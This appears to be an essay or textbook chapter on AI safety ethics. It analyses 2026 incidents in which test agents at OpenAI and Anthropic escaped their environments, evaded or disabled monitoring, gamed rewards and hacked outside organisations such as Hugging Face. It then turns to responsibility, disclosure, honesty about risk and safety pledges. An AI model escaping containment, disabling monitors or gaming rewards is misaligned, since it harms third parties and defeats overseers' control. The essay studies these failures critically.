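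California considers the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI can fairly reply that its agents combined previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. But a tester only has to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact route to it. A persistent model told to hack, with fewer safeguards than usual, might well hack the wrong target, and OpenAI staff had already seen forbidden internet access in May.

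OpenAI says it used weaker safeguards because it wanted to measure what the models could do. That is a good reason to remove a filter that makes a model refuse, since refusals would hide the ability, but a poor reason to leave off a monitor that only observes. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This may overstate how well the July monitors would have worked, because the company has since improved them using what it learned from the incident.

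OpenAI's most serious failure was probably that it did not stop testing. After the outage in early July, it repaired the damaged service and resumed testing within days, before the people in charge understood that agents had been communicating. Agents were still active inside OpenAI's network a week after they had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI did better at telling those affected, notifying Hugging Face about a day after making the connection. But Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and ended it without help, KQED reported. The FBI also already knew, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Poor monitoring makes this part of the duty harder to meet too, because a company cannot warn people about an attack it has not noticed.

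In its reply to the lawsuit, OpenAI said the state was singling it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Other companies have indeed had similar failures. Anthropic, which has also described its incidents to Congress, reported agents that escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that models under test at Anthropic and Meta had reached real organisations. METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaving agents across the major companies.

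Those cases make it unfair to treat OpenAI as uniquely careless, but they do little to excuse it, because a failure that keeps happening across an industry is easier to foresee. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar defence from the owners of tugboats that had missed a storm warning because they had no working radios. Few tugs carried them, but Hand held that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The same standard applies to Anthropic, whose staff also had reason to expect more escapes after seeing the first one.

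### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in judging public officials. So many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result, and each can blame someone else. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing some of them. Programmers, managers, hospital staff and the manufacturer all played a part.

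Everyone involved in the ExploitGym tests could offer a partial excuse too. The engineers who built the test environment had checked it and didn't know about the flaws. The team that noticed the message board in May was not running the July tests. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what that team had seen. Senior managers could say that nobody had brought them a reason to stop.

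Thompson's answer was to judge each person by what they did and could have known, instead of blaming only the person at the top or the group as a whole. On that approach, the engineers should have asked what would happen if the environment leaked, and whether anyone would notice. Staff who saw the signs in May should have made sure the warning reached someone with the power to stop the tests, rather than only leaving a note for colleagues. Managers should have made sure that someone had that power and could use it without ruining their career. Managers are also answerable for a schedule that allowed testing to resume so quickly, although OpenAI did not state in its summary of findings who approved the restart or whether anyone pressed for it.

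The company is fully responsible. It chose the tests, decided which safeguards to leave off and stood to benefit from the results, and it can pay for damage that no engineer could afford. But the company's responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's. If a court made OpenAI pay for all of Hugging Face's losses, an engineer who had ignored a warning would still have done wrong.

Nissenbaum also warned against blaming the computer. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, found it "mind-blowing" that the attack had happened autonomously, and it is true that no person ordered it. That makes the incident more alarming, but OpenAI is no less responsible, just as the owner of a dangerous dog is still to blame if it attacks without a command.

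### What safety engineers would have required

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who investigated the Therac-25 accidents with Clark Turner, found problems well beyond a programming error. Earlier versions of the machine had mechanical locks that prevented an overdose, but the manufacturer left these out and relied on the software. When hospitals reported injuries, the manufacturer insisted that an overdose was impossible and did not properly warn other hospitals.

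Leveson developed a general theory from cases like this in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Accidents often happen even though every part works as its makers intended, because nobody has enforced a limit on how the parts behave together. In July, for example, the agents left messages in a service that OpenAI used to supply them with software. According to METR, the service's makers had not designed it to isolate its users from one another. The fault lay in giving it to hundreds of agents that had to be kept isolated.

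An engineer following Leveson would have started with the accident to prevent, such as a hacking model reaching an outside company, and then listed every way the controls could fail to prevent it, including failures by people. The engineer would probably then have required at least one barrier that did not depend on the shared software, a named person with authority to stop the tests, and a rule against restarting until somebody had explained the last failure. The engineer could have done all this without knowing about the particular flaws the agents found. Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of AI systems, argued in 2022 that AI developers should adopt this approach and analyse the surrounding organisation along with the model.

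Older methods need some adjustment because AI agents, unlike valves, can look for a way round the safety system. The July agents spent days doing so and shared what they found. One determined search may defeat two barriers that seem independent. People who test hacking models therefore have to think like security staff facing an intruder as well as engineers preventing a breakdown.

### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

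In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards models for successful results, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, while staff strengthened the research environments and extended monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while staff used smaller runs to study the models' behavior and check the safeguards. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The second pause suggests that the August repairs were incomplete. It also suggests that OpenAI had become more willing to stop, because in early July a broken internal service had halted the tests only briefly.

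Under one of the August rules, staff are expected to pause the work if monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An engineer who suspects danger no longer has to prove it first, which would have helped the overruled engineer in the earlier example.

Even under the rule, an agent could have had an hour, because OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting suspicious activity and then allowed another 30 minutes to investigate. By November the company kept frontier training off the live internet and stopped a job automatically if monitors detected a connection. A central system could also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These safeguards all depend on working monitors, and according to Boone, California's complaint cites OpenAI's own report in October that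 agents used by its staff could disable monitoring.

OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release to the public. Safety cases are meant to supply the evidence for these reviews. The early guidelines OpenAI published in September cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. A staged review addresses the July failure better than a review at launch would, because the model that did most of the damage was never intended for release.

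Critics mostly welcomed the company's caution but not its control over the decisions. In late September OpenAI also held back a new model after safety tests. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected academics' responses. Fazl Barez of Oxford was glad that a company would stop a release but wanted independent oversight of such choices. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield thought that talk of slowing down missed the point, and asked for enforceable government rules. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's in London warned that tests of single agents may not predict how a group of them will behave, which is close to what happened in July.

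METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the root causes of the worst ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers. Its own inquiry fell short of that, because OpenAI chose the questions and could remove non-public information from the report. METR also admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. Airlines cannot set such terms for American air accident investigators, whose agency decides what to examine and publish. OpenAI has since let in outside assessors for a wider pilot, but the arrangement is voluntary and the company can end it when it wants.

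### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal tests

The European Union's AI Act does not cover research, testing and development on AI models before a company puts them on the market or into service. The model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, was for research only, so the Act seems not to cover tests of it.

Two arguments could get around this exclusion. The stronger one concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model that took part. If a model is already on the European market and powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its maker must assess and reduce that risk, keep the model secure and report serious incidents, and it would be odd if those duties lapsed whenever the company ran a test. The weaker argument is that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the incident involved Hugging Face's real servers. But the Act defines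 such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and an escape does not fit that definition well.

The Act therefore probably applies more easily to tests of released models than to tests of unreleased ones. That is backwards for this kind of danger, since a company's most capable model is often unreleased. The exclusion made more sense when an unreleased model could not affect anyone outside the company. It does not displace other law, so a victim could still sue for negligence.

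### Safety research that makes models more capable

Safety research can do harm even when every test stays contained. A method for making models follow instructions may also make them more useful and so speed up the race among AI developers, as happened with training on human feedback. A study of how criminals could use models may help them do so. Researchers call such work dual-use.

Richard Ren and colleagues tried to measure part of this overlap in *Safetywashing* (2024). For each of dozens of models, they combined scores on standard ability tests into a single capability score. They then calculated how closely this score correlated with the models' scores on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores ranked the models identically, and 0 would mean no relationship.

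Two well-known safety benchmarks had correlations of around 0.8 with capability: ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. At that level, capability accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in the models' rankings (0.8 × 0.8). A company could therefore train a larger model and announce the higher scores as progress on safety.

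Results differed on other benchmarks. Resistance to users who try to talk a model out of its safeguards was only weakly related to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were less safe. Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to show progress that general improvements in AI would not have produced.

This is useful advice, but the study compared different models and did not test whether any particular safety method makes a model more capable. A low correlation also doesn't guarantee quality, since random numbers would have a correlation of about zero. And some safety problems matter even though capability helps to solve them. For example, a medical chatbot that gives fewer wrong doses is safer even if it improved only because it became more capable.

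The models in the study are now several generations old, and later work has given clearer examples of safety changing independently of capability. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from a model's training data. This reduced the model's knowledge of the subject and made it resistant to retraining on it, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. OpenAI saw safety worsen during one of the training runs behind Internal Model 1. As the run went on, agents tried more often to get round the limits of their environment, and the run then reinforced this behaviour.

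A researcher proposing a safety method should report how it affects a model's general ability as well as its safety. Colleagues can then ask whether a safety team should fund a method that makes a model much better at long tasks but only slightly more honest.

### Whether to publish

The argument for publishing a dangerous finding is that other people need it to protect themselves. Hugging Face had to know how the agents got in, and other AI companies needed to know that agents could cooperate across separate tests. Outsiders can also correct mistakes in published work, and the public has a claim to know about risks it never accepted. If attackers are likely to find the same weakness soon, keeping it secret mostly prevents defenders from learning about it.

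However, publication is permanent, and a detailed account can teach an attack to people who could not have worked it out themselves. AI models now read research too. Some of the July agents studied the ExploitGym paper and its public code, which helped them find the answers and gave them the false belief about scoring that kept the attack going. People who build dangerous-capability tests now have to consider that the models they test may read what they publish.

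Security researchers have a partial solution. They report a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, allow time for the repair, and then publish. OpenAI took the first step when it told the maker of the shared service about a flaw its agents had used. The approach works less well for a weakness in how models learn, because there may be no quick repair and every developer may have the same problem.

Researchers can often warn about a danger without publishing the details someone would need to cause it. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to look for new medicines, reported that they had set their software to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including a known nerve agent. They published the warning but withheld the list, which would have helped a poisoner a great deal and added little for policymakers. Deciding what to withhold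 is harder when other researchers need the details to check the claim, as they would with a new method for detecting deception.

Withholding details can also benefit a company in ways unrelated to safety. OpenAI limited how many of the agents' raw thoughts METR could print, in order to protect its intellectual property. But METR had seen more than a thousand full transcripts, and it stated on the first page of its report that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Researchers who withhold part of a finding could ask an outsider who has read all of it to make a similar statement.

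## Honesty about risk

Safety staff and executives choose what to withhold whenever they describe a risk, and they can deceive people without saying anything untrue. Some information is withheld to protect the public, such as the recipe for a poison, but withholding a failed test usually protects only the company.

### Lying, misleading, withholding and overstating

Suppose researchers detect a model breaking out of its test environment in 3 of 1,000 runs, and they suspect that their monitors missed other escapes. They could give the public a false picture in several ways:

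| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Asserting something one believes to be false, so that others will believe it | "The model has never escaped." |
| Misleading by emphasis | Choosing true statements that lead people to a false conclusion | "We detected no escape in 99.7 per cent of runs." |
| Withholding | Not telling people something that matters to them | Publishing a system card that leaves out the escapes |
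| Overstating | Expressing more confidence than the evidence supports | "Our tests prove that the model is safe." |

Researchers can also exaggerate a danger. Announcing that this model would escape from any environment, for example, would go beyond the evidence.

A safety professional should not lie about a risk, overstate it or mislead people about it. Many people think misleading is less bad than lying, because the listeners draw the false conclusion themselves. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argued in 2012 that this difference usually doesn't matter morally. It is an especially poor excuse for an expert, because the public cannot check a company's tests and has to rely on the natural meaning of what the expert says.

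It is sometimes right to withhold information about a risk. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed more cases of Claude acting in unintended ways on outside websites, some of them run by government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the company did not name the agencies because some of the affected parties had asked it not to, but that it had notified each of them and briefed the White House. The people who had to act therefore had the information, and the White House responded with a reporting mandate for AI companies (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). Withholding a fact becomes deceptive when knowing it would change how people understand what the speaker has already told them.

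Staff also have some duty to correct their employer's misstatements. A researcher who wrote or approved a false statement should correct it. If an executive misuses a researcher's results in a speech, the researcher should ask the executive for a correction, because the public will assume the safety team stands behind the claim. Staff don't have to rebut every careless remark by the marketing department, but the more serious the error and the fewer people who know the truth, the harder it is to justify staying silent.

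### Anthropic's letter to Congress

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic said the models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning.

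Greg Casar, a congressman from Texas, and dozens of colleagues questioned this in a letter on 10 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that models often omit the real causes of their behaviour from their written reasoning, and asked whether the company had tested Claude's supposed belief in any other way.

Anthropic replied on 24 August. According to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose list of complaints Mowshowitz reprints, the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. A week later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

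On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its July explanation and admitted it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based solely on what Claude said. By then its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 model from various points in the incident, with clearer evidence each time that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, said publicly that the account given to Congress was a mistake and not the company's best understanding. Amodei later agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

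There is no evidence that Anthropic believed the letter was false. The misconfiguration was real, and even in September Anthropic had found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task. But Casar had asked whether this was an alignment failure, and most readers would have understood the reply as a no. The same letter contained evidence for an alignment failure. According to Casar (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had recognised that its next step would be a real attack if the environment was real, and had then "convinced itself" that it was in a simulation. The letter therefore misled through its emphasis and overstated how much Anthropic knew.

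Casar also complained that Anthropic was withholding information. The company had not released the logs, had given few results from its follow-up experiments, and had not said how often its models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year. It also had not answered Casar's question about whether the three incidents were the only ones. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, which its first search had missed. An earlier assurance that there were only three would have been false, but the company could have said that it did not yet know.

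Anthropic can say in its defence that it disclosed the incidents quickly, investigated further and published evidence against its own account. This defence excuses the July explanation better than the August letter, because by August legislators had identified the weak point and the company was already running experiments on it. In the letter, Anthropic could have written that a misconfiguration gave the models access and that it was still studying why they attacked. It should also send Congress a second letter with a correction, since legislators may never read a long technical post.

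Rep. Greg Casar also called OpenAI's reply about the Hugging Face break-in insufficient, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), which reports that OpenAI had not released its logs either.

### Amodei's television answer

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction that divided scientists, the Pentagon and Washington, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). That month the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei, "Do you earnestly believe that AI could kill all humans?"

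Soares, writing as So8res, objected that Amodei changed the subject. Amodei insisted that Coxon had not mainly been expressing concern about Anthropic, but Coxon rejected that description almost immediately. According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to an answer was saying that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high".

The best defence of Amodei is that he told CBS News in another television interview that month, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks and that "we need to slow down". Someone trying to hide the danger would hardly say that on national television. He may also think extinction is much less likely than the 25 per cent chance he gave in 2025 of AI going very badly, since many terrible outcomes would leave most people alive. A plain yes could also have been reported in a headline without any probability.

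This is a good defence against a charge of lying, but Amodei's answer was still misleading. Cooper asked whether AI *could* kill everyone, and Amodei's public record suggests that his answer is yes. Many viewers would not have seen the other interview. If he still held anything like his 2025 estimate, "not all that high" was a strange way to describe it, since people would not say that about a one in four chance of a bridge collapsing. His mistake about Coxon may have been an honest misreading, but once Coxon objected, Amodei owed him a correction.

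### When staff and company disagree

Axios reported in November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies replied that they might slow down or hold back, but their replies don't establish how many employees have these doubts.

The doubts don't prove the companies' public statements false. An employee could accept Anthropic's August judgement that the risk from its models was low and still oppose releasing a stronger one. A company also doesn't have to publish every internal argument, since doing so would make staff less willing to argue. But Anthropic used a survey of 16 employees as evidence when it released Opus 4.6. A company that cites favourable staff opinion also has to report unfavourable opinion, or the public will take its silence to mean that staff agree.

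An outside organisation could survey safety staff anonymously before each major release, and the company could publish the question, the response rate and the spread of answers. Suppose 120 of 200 staff reply and 48 of them, or 40 per cent, think the release is unsafe. Depending on what the other 80 think, the share of all safety staff who think so could be anywhere from 24 to 64 per cent. The survey should not decide the release, because staff can be wrong too, but if many of the people closest to the tests think a release is unsafe, the public has a right to know that and why.

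### Missing system cards and criticism of rivals

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of documentation "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. But xAI had not published the results, and it did not release a model card until August.

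A missing system card is a form of withholding. When xAI released Grok 4 without one, users could not tell whether the company had found the model safe, had found problems or had hardly tested it. A late card leaves users equally uninformed until it appears. OpenAI had also released GPT-4.1 without a system card that April, arguing that it was not a frontier model, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, so leaving one out can now break the law.

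According to Mowshowitz, Musk has since said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. Mowshowitz found this "bonkers crazy". This arrangement would help explain a missing system card, since work is easily left undone when no one in particular is responsible for it.

Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor. The worry is reasonable, but people at rival companies are among the few who can recognise a missing test, and if they all kept quiet, the public would lose some of the best-informed criticism. NSPE's code forbids engineers to injure other engineers' reputations falsely or maliciously, but lets those who work in industry compare their products with other suppliers'. By that standard, the criticism of xAI was fair. It concerned an omission that anyone could check, both men's employers were publicly known,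 and Marks acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own release practices.

Amodei's criticism of OpenAI in March 2026 was harder to justify. In a leaked staff memo, he called OpenAI's safety claims about its Pentagon work "20% real and 80% safety theater" and its public messaging "straight up lies". He apologised for the tone the next day. *Amodei’s Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake*, an opinion piece from RoboRhythms, argues that Pentagon contracts announced in May proved him right. Later contracts could show that OpenAI's claims were wrong, but an accusation of lying also needs evidence that its leaders knew this at the time. The percentages were only an insult, though they could be mistaken for measurements. A professional who criticises a rival should name the missing test or false claim, and should discuss motive only with evidence.

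### Publishing one's own failures

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discloses the kind of failures that companies usually keep to themselves. Mowshowitz lists several of them. The company had let its grading process see models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, which could teach a model to hide its real reasons. It had also trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and let unrestricted, unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources.

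Anthropic reported more failures at the end of that month. In February it had thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and its checks flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks. Human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

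Admissions like these are more believable than criticism of a rival because they can hurt the company making them. Mowshowitz found some of the August report alarming but was moderately reassured by it overall, provided that Anthropic had not left out the worst. Outsiders cannot check whether it did. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the report but had not done so.

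Disclosure also doesn't make a weak argument stronger. Anthropic argued in the report that its monitoring would probably catch serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had failed to notice its own models hacking real organisations until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records.

Critics can make companies more or less willing to be honest in this way. If they treat a published failure as worse than a hidden one, executives will learn to publish less. A fair critic would condemn the failure as much as it deserves and separately credit the company for reporting it. American aviation has a similar arrangement. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA get limited protection from penalties. That protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and AI companies should not expect reporting a break-in to excuse it either.

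### The charge of spreading fear

Other critics think AI insiders exaggerate the danger. Bryan Cantrill, a co-founder of the computer maker Oxide, argued in a 2023 talk that building real things also takes teamwork, persistence and practical experience, so intelligence alone would not enable a program to destroy humanity. If he is right, insiders who talk about extinction are frightening people without good reason. That would be a serious wrong, because frightened people may give up their plans or support bad laws.

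Cantrill's argument works best against stories in which a single machine defeats humanity by thinking. It is weaker against AI agents that work together for days, as hundreds did in the attack on Hugging Face. Still, insiders who argue from a break-in at a software company to human extinction need to explain the many steps in between.

Some critics focus more on motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. 404 Media reported that Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) reports that the company said it would prefer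 a national standard but supported California's efforts because it could not wait for Congress. The charge fits California's SB 53 poorly, because the law's heaviest duties fall on the largest developers, including Anthropic. But Clark's description of AI as a "creature" can be criticised for conveying alarm without telling readers which behaviour is unpredictable or how often it occurs.

Donald Trump has largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). On 1 July 2026, *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported a specialist's view that Anthropic's dire warnings about its own AI were "pure hype". Within weeks, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had hacked real organisations, so at least the warnings about hacking had substance.

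Warnings can be accurate and still work as marketing, since a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) says that a commercial Anthropic ran in July 2026, about asking "hard questions", implied that the technology could kill everyone. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, said in a debate reported by Semafor that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but that its mission is hypocritical because the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem. Cigarette companies' warnings would have been true even if they had increased sales. A company's benefit from a warning is a reason to check the warning, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false.

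A better test of honesty is whether a company describes the danger the same way to every audience. In July, Anthropic advertised its willingness to face hard questions about AI, and in August it gave Congress the mildest available explanation of its own models' hacking. A company that sounds alarming when it wants to impress people and reassuring when it faces scrutiny is misleading them, even if every sentence is true. Critics who say Anthropic exaggerates the danger and critics who say it downplays the danger may therefore both be right about different statements.

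### Stating a probability that nobody can measure

People can agree on a word such as "low" and still have very different probabilities in mind. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped write the warning, meant a chance of about 65 per cent. He asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

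Anthropic described the risk of a model's unauthorised actions contributing to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". It also published an internal review and an independent one by METR, so readers could test that judgement. Anthropic's Sam Bowman was more informative in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk from November 2025, because he said which claim he believed and where it might fail. He was "pretty convinced" that current models had no hidden malign intentions, but he did not think the company could rule out rare failures in which something throws a model off its normal behaviour.

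Numbers are clearer than words, but a single number can mislead. Suppose five researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent. The middle estimate is 5 per cent. The ordinary average is about 15 per cent, because the highest figure raises it, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the five figures and takes the fifth root, is about 3.5 per cent. A company could truthfully publish whichever figure suited it. To be honest about the risk, it should also publish the range, and say how many people gave estimates and who chose those people. Anthropic declined to give a figure for the danger of AI taking over AI research because its staff had no consensus, but a range is most useful when people disagree.

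An honest estimate also has to specify the outcome, the period it covers and the speaker's assumptions about safeguards and regulation. The speaker should say whether it comes from data, a model or personal judgement, and what evidence would change it. Calling the number a guess mostly answers some people's objection that numbers make guesses look scientific, and listeners who are given no number are left to invent their own.

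Amodei could have told Cooper: "Yes, I think it could. Last year I put the chance of AI going very badly at 25 per cent. That was only a judgement, and other experts give much higher and much lower figures." He would also have needed to say whether his estimate had changed and how much of it was the chance of everyone dying, which was what Cooper had asked about.

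## Keeping published safety promises

People can plan around a promise because it is supposed to hold even when the person who made it would now rather do something else, whereas an honest estimate should change whenever the evidence does. Frontier AI companies have published several promises about safety, the best known of which Anthropic made in 2023 and replaced in February 2026.

### What makes a pledge a promise

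A company can announce a plan without promising anything. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explained the difference in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Suppose Ann deliberately leads Ben to count on her doing something, knowing he wants to be sure of it. Roughly, Ann must then do it unless Ben releases her or she has some special justification.

Several groups want assurance about AI safety. A researcher may choose an employer because it has promised to stop if its work becomes dangerous, and a legislator may decide to delay a strict law. Business customers may tell clients that their AI supplier is careful. Executives at a rival company may be more willing to pay for expensive safeguards if they expect other companies to do the same.

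Anthropic invited people to rely on its responsible scaling policy, which it called a "public commitment". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company wrote that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and that the pledge to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. A regulator who read that could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would pause even if other companies did not.

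A person can release someone from a promise made to them, but nobody can release a company from a promise to the whole public, so the terms the company sets in advance for changing it matter more. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the board to change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. On a broad reading, the board could remove any commitment, which would mean the pledge only described what the company was doing at the time.

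A narrower reading fits the text better. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental. The one situation in which it said it might loosen the restrictions substantially was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and it would consult governments before acting. Anthropic would hardly have needed this exception if the board could drop the pledge whenever competition made it inconvenient.

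### From a commitment to a recommendation

The original policy used AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safeguards for the next level.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic put the stricter standards in the recommendations and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

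| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | What rivals' conduct could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever the required safeguards were not ready | Nothing, outside an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Whenever the required safeguards were not ready | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If it had a significant lead, or if all its close competitors had strong safety measures | Outside those two cases, Anthropic promises no delay |

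The two remaining conditions apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Suppose Anthropic has such a model, and a rival with poor safety practices is two months behind. Anthropic doesn't have a secure lead, and its competitors are not all careful, so it has not promised to delay. This is probably the most likely situation, and the public would badly want somebody to be careful in it. The critic CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be shorter than a month, which suggests that the first condition will seldom apply.

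Anthropic had loosened smaller promises before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. It dropped that commitment in March 2025 and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That May it activated the third level. The same month, it narrowed that level's security requirement, which no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

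Each change may have been sensible. Anthropic, for example, says it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval led to rushed tests. The company had finished one round three days late and reported the lapse itself. But people can't rely much on a rule if the company tends to relax it shortly before it becomes hard to follow.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' replies

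Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time in February 2026 that no one would benefit if the company stopped training models. He did not think unilateral commitments made sense when AI was advancing so quickly and competitors were racing ahead.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one did little to persuade governments or other companies to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards for later levels, since the research organisation RAND had reported that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

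Anthropic could have defined the later levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. This deserves some credit, because outsiders would have found loose definitions much harder to notice than a public rewrite. The company also added duties, including regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review of those reports.

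Critics replied that the change would intensify the race that had prompted it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company a reason to weaken its commitments further. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the policy, also told *Time* he feared that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without any one moment setting off an alarm.

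### Whether a pause by one company is pointless

Anthropic's main defence is that if it paused and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Even if rivals do continue, the argument holds only if a pause would leave the total danger at least as high as before, and whether it would depends on the danger in question.

The defence works fairly well for misuse. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon will look for the least protected model that is good enough. If a rival already offers such a model, withholding Claude prevents little misuse.

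It works less well for accidents inside a company, such as a model escaping or sabotaging its successors. If five companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this way, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵). If one company pauses and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 7.8 per cent (1 − 0.98⁴). The pause would fail to reduce the overall risk only if it raised the risk at each of the other four to about 2.5 per cent. That could happen if frustrated researchers left for a careless rival, or if the paused company lost its influence over the others. A company that relies on this effect should estimate its size, but Anthropic's policy contains no such estimate.

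The defence is strongest if the first company to build superintelligence will determine everyone's future. A careful company that stopped just before building it could leave that decision to a reckless one. Even then, a short pause might be worthwhile if the careful company had enough of a lead.

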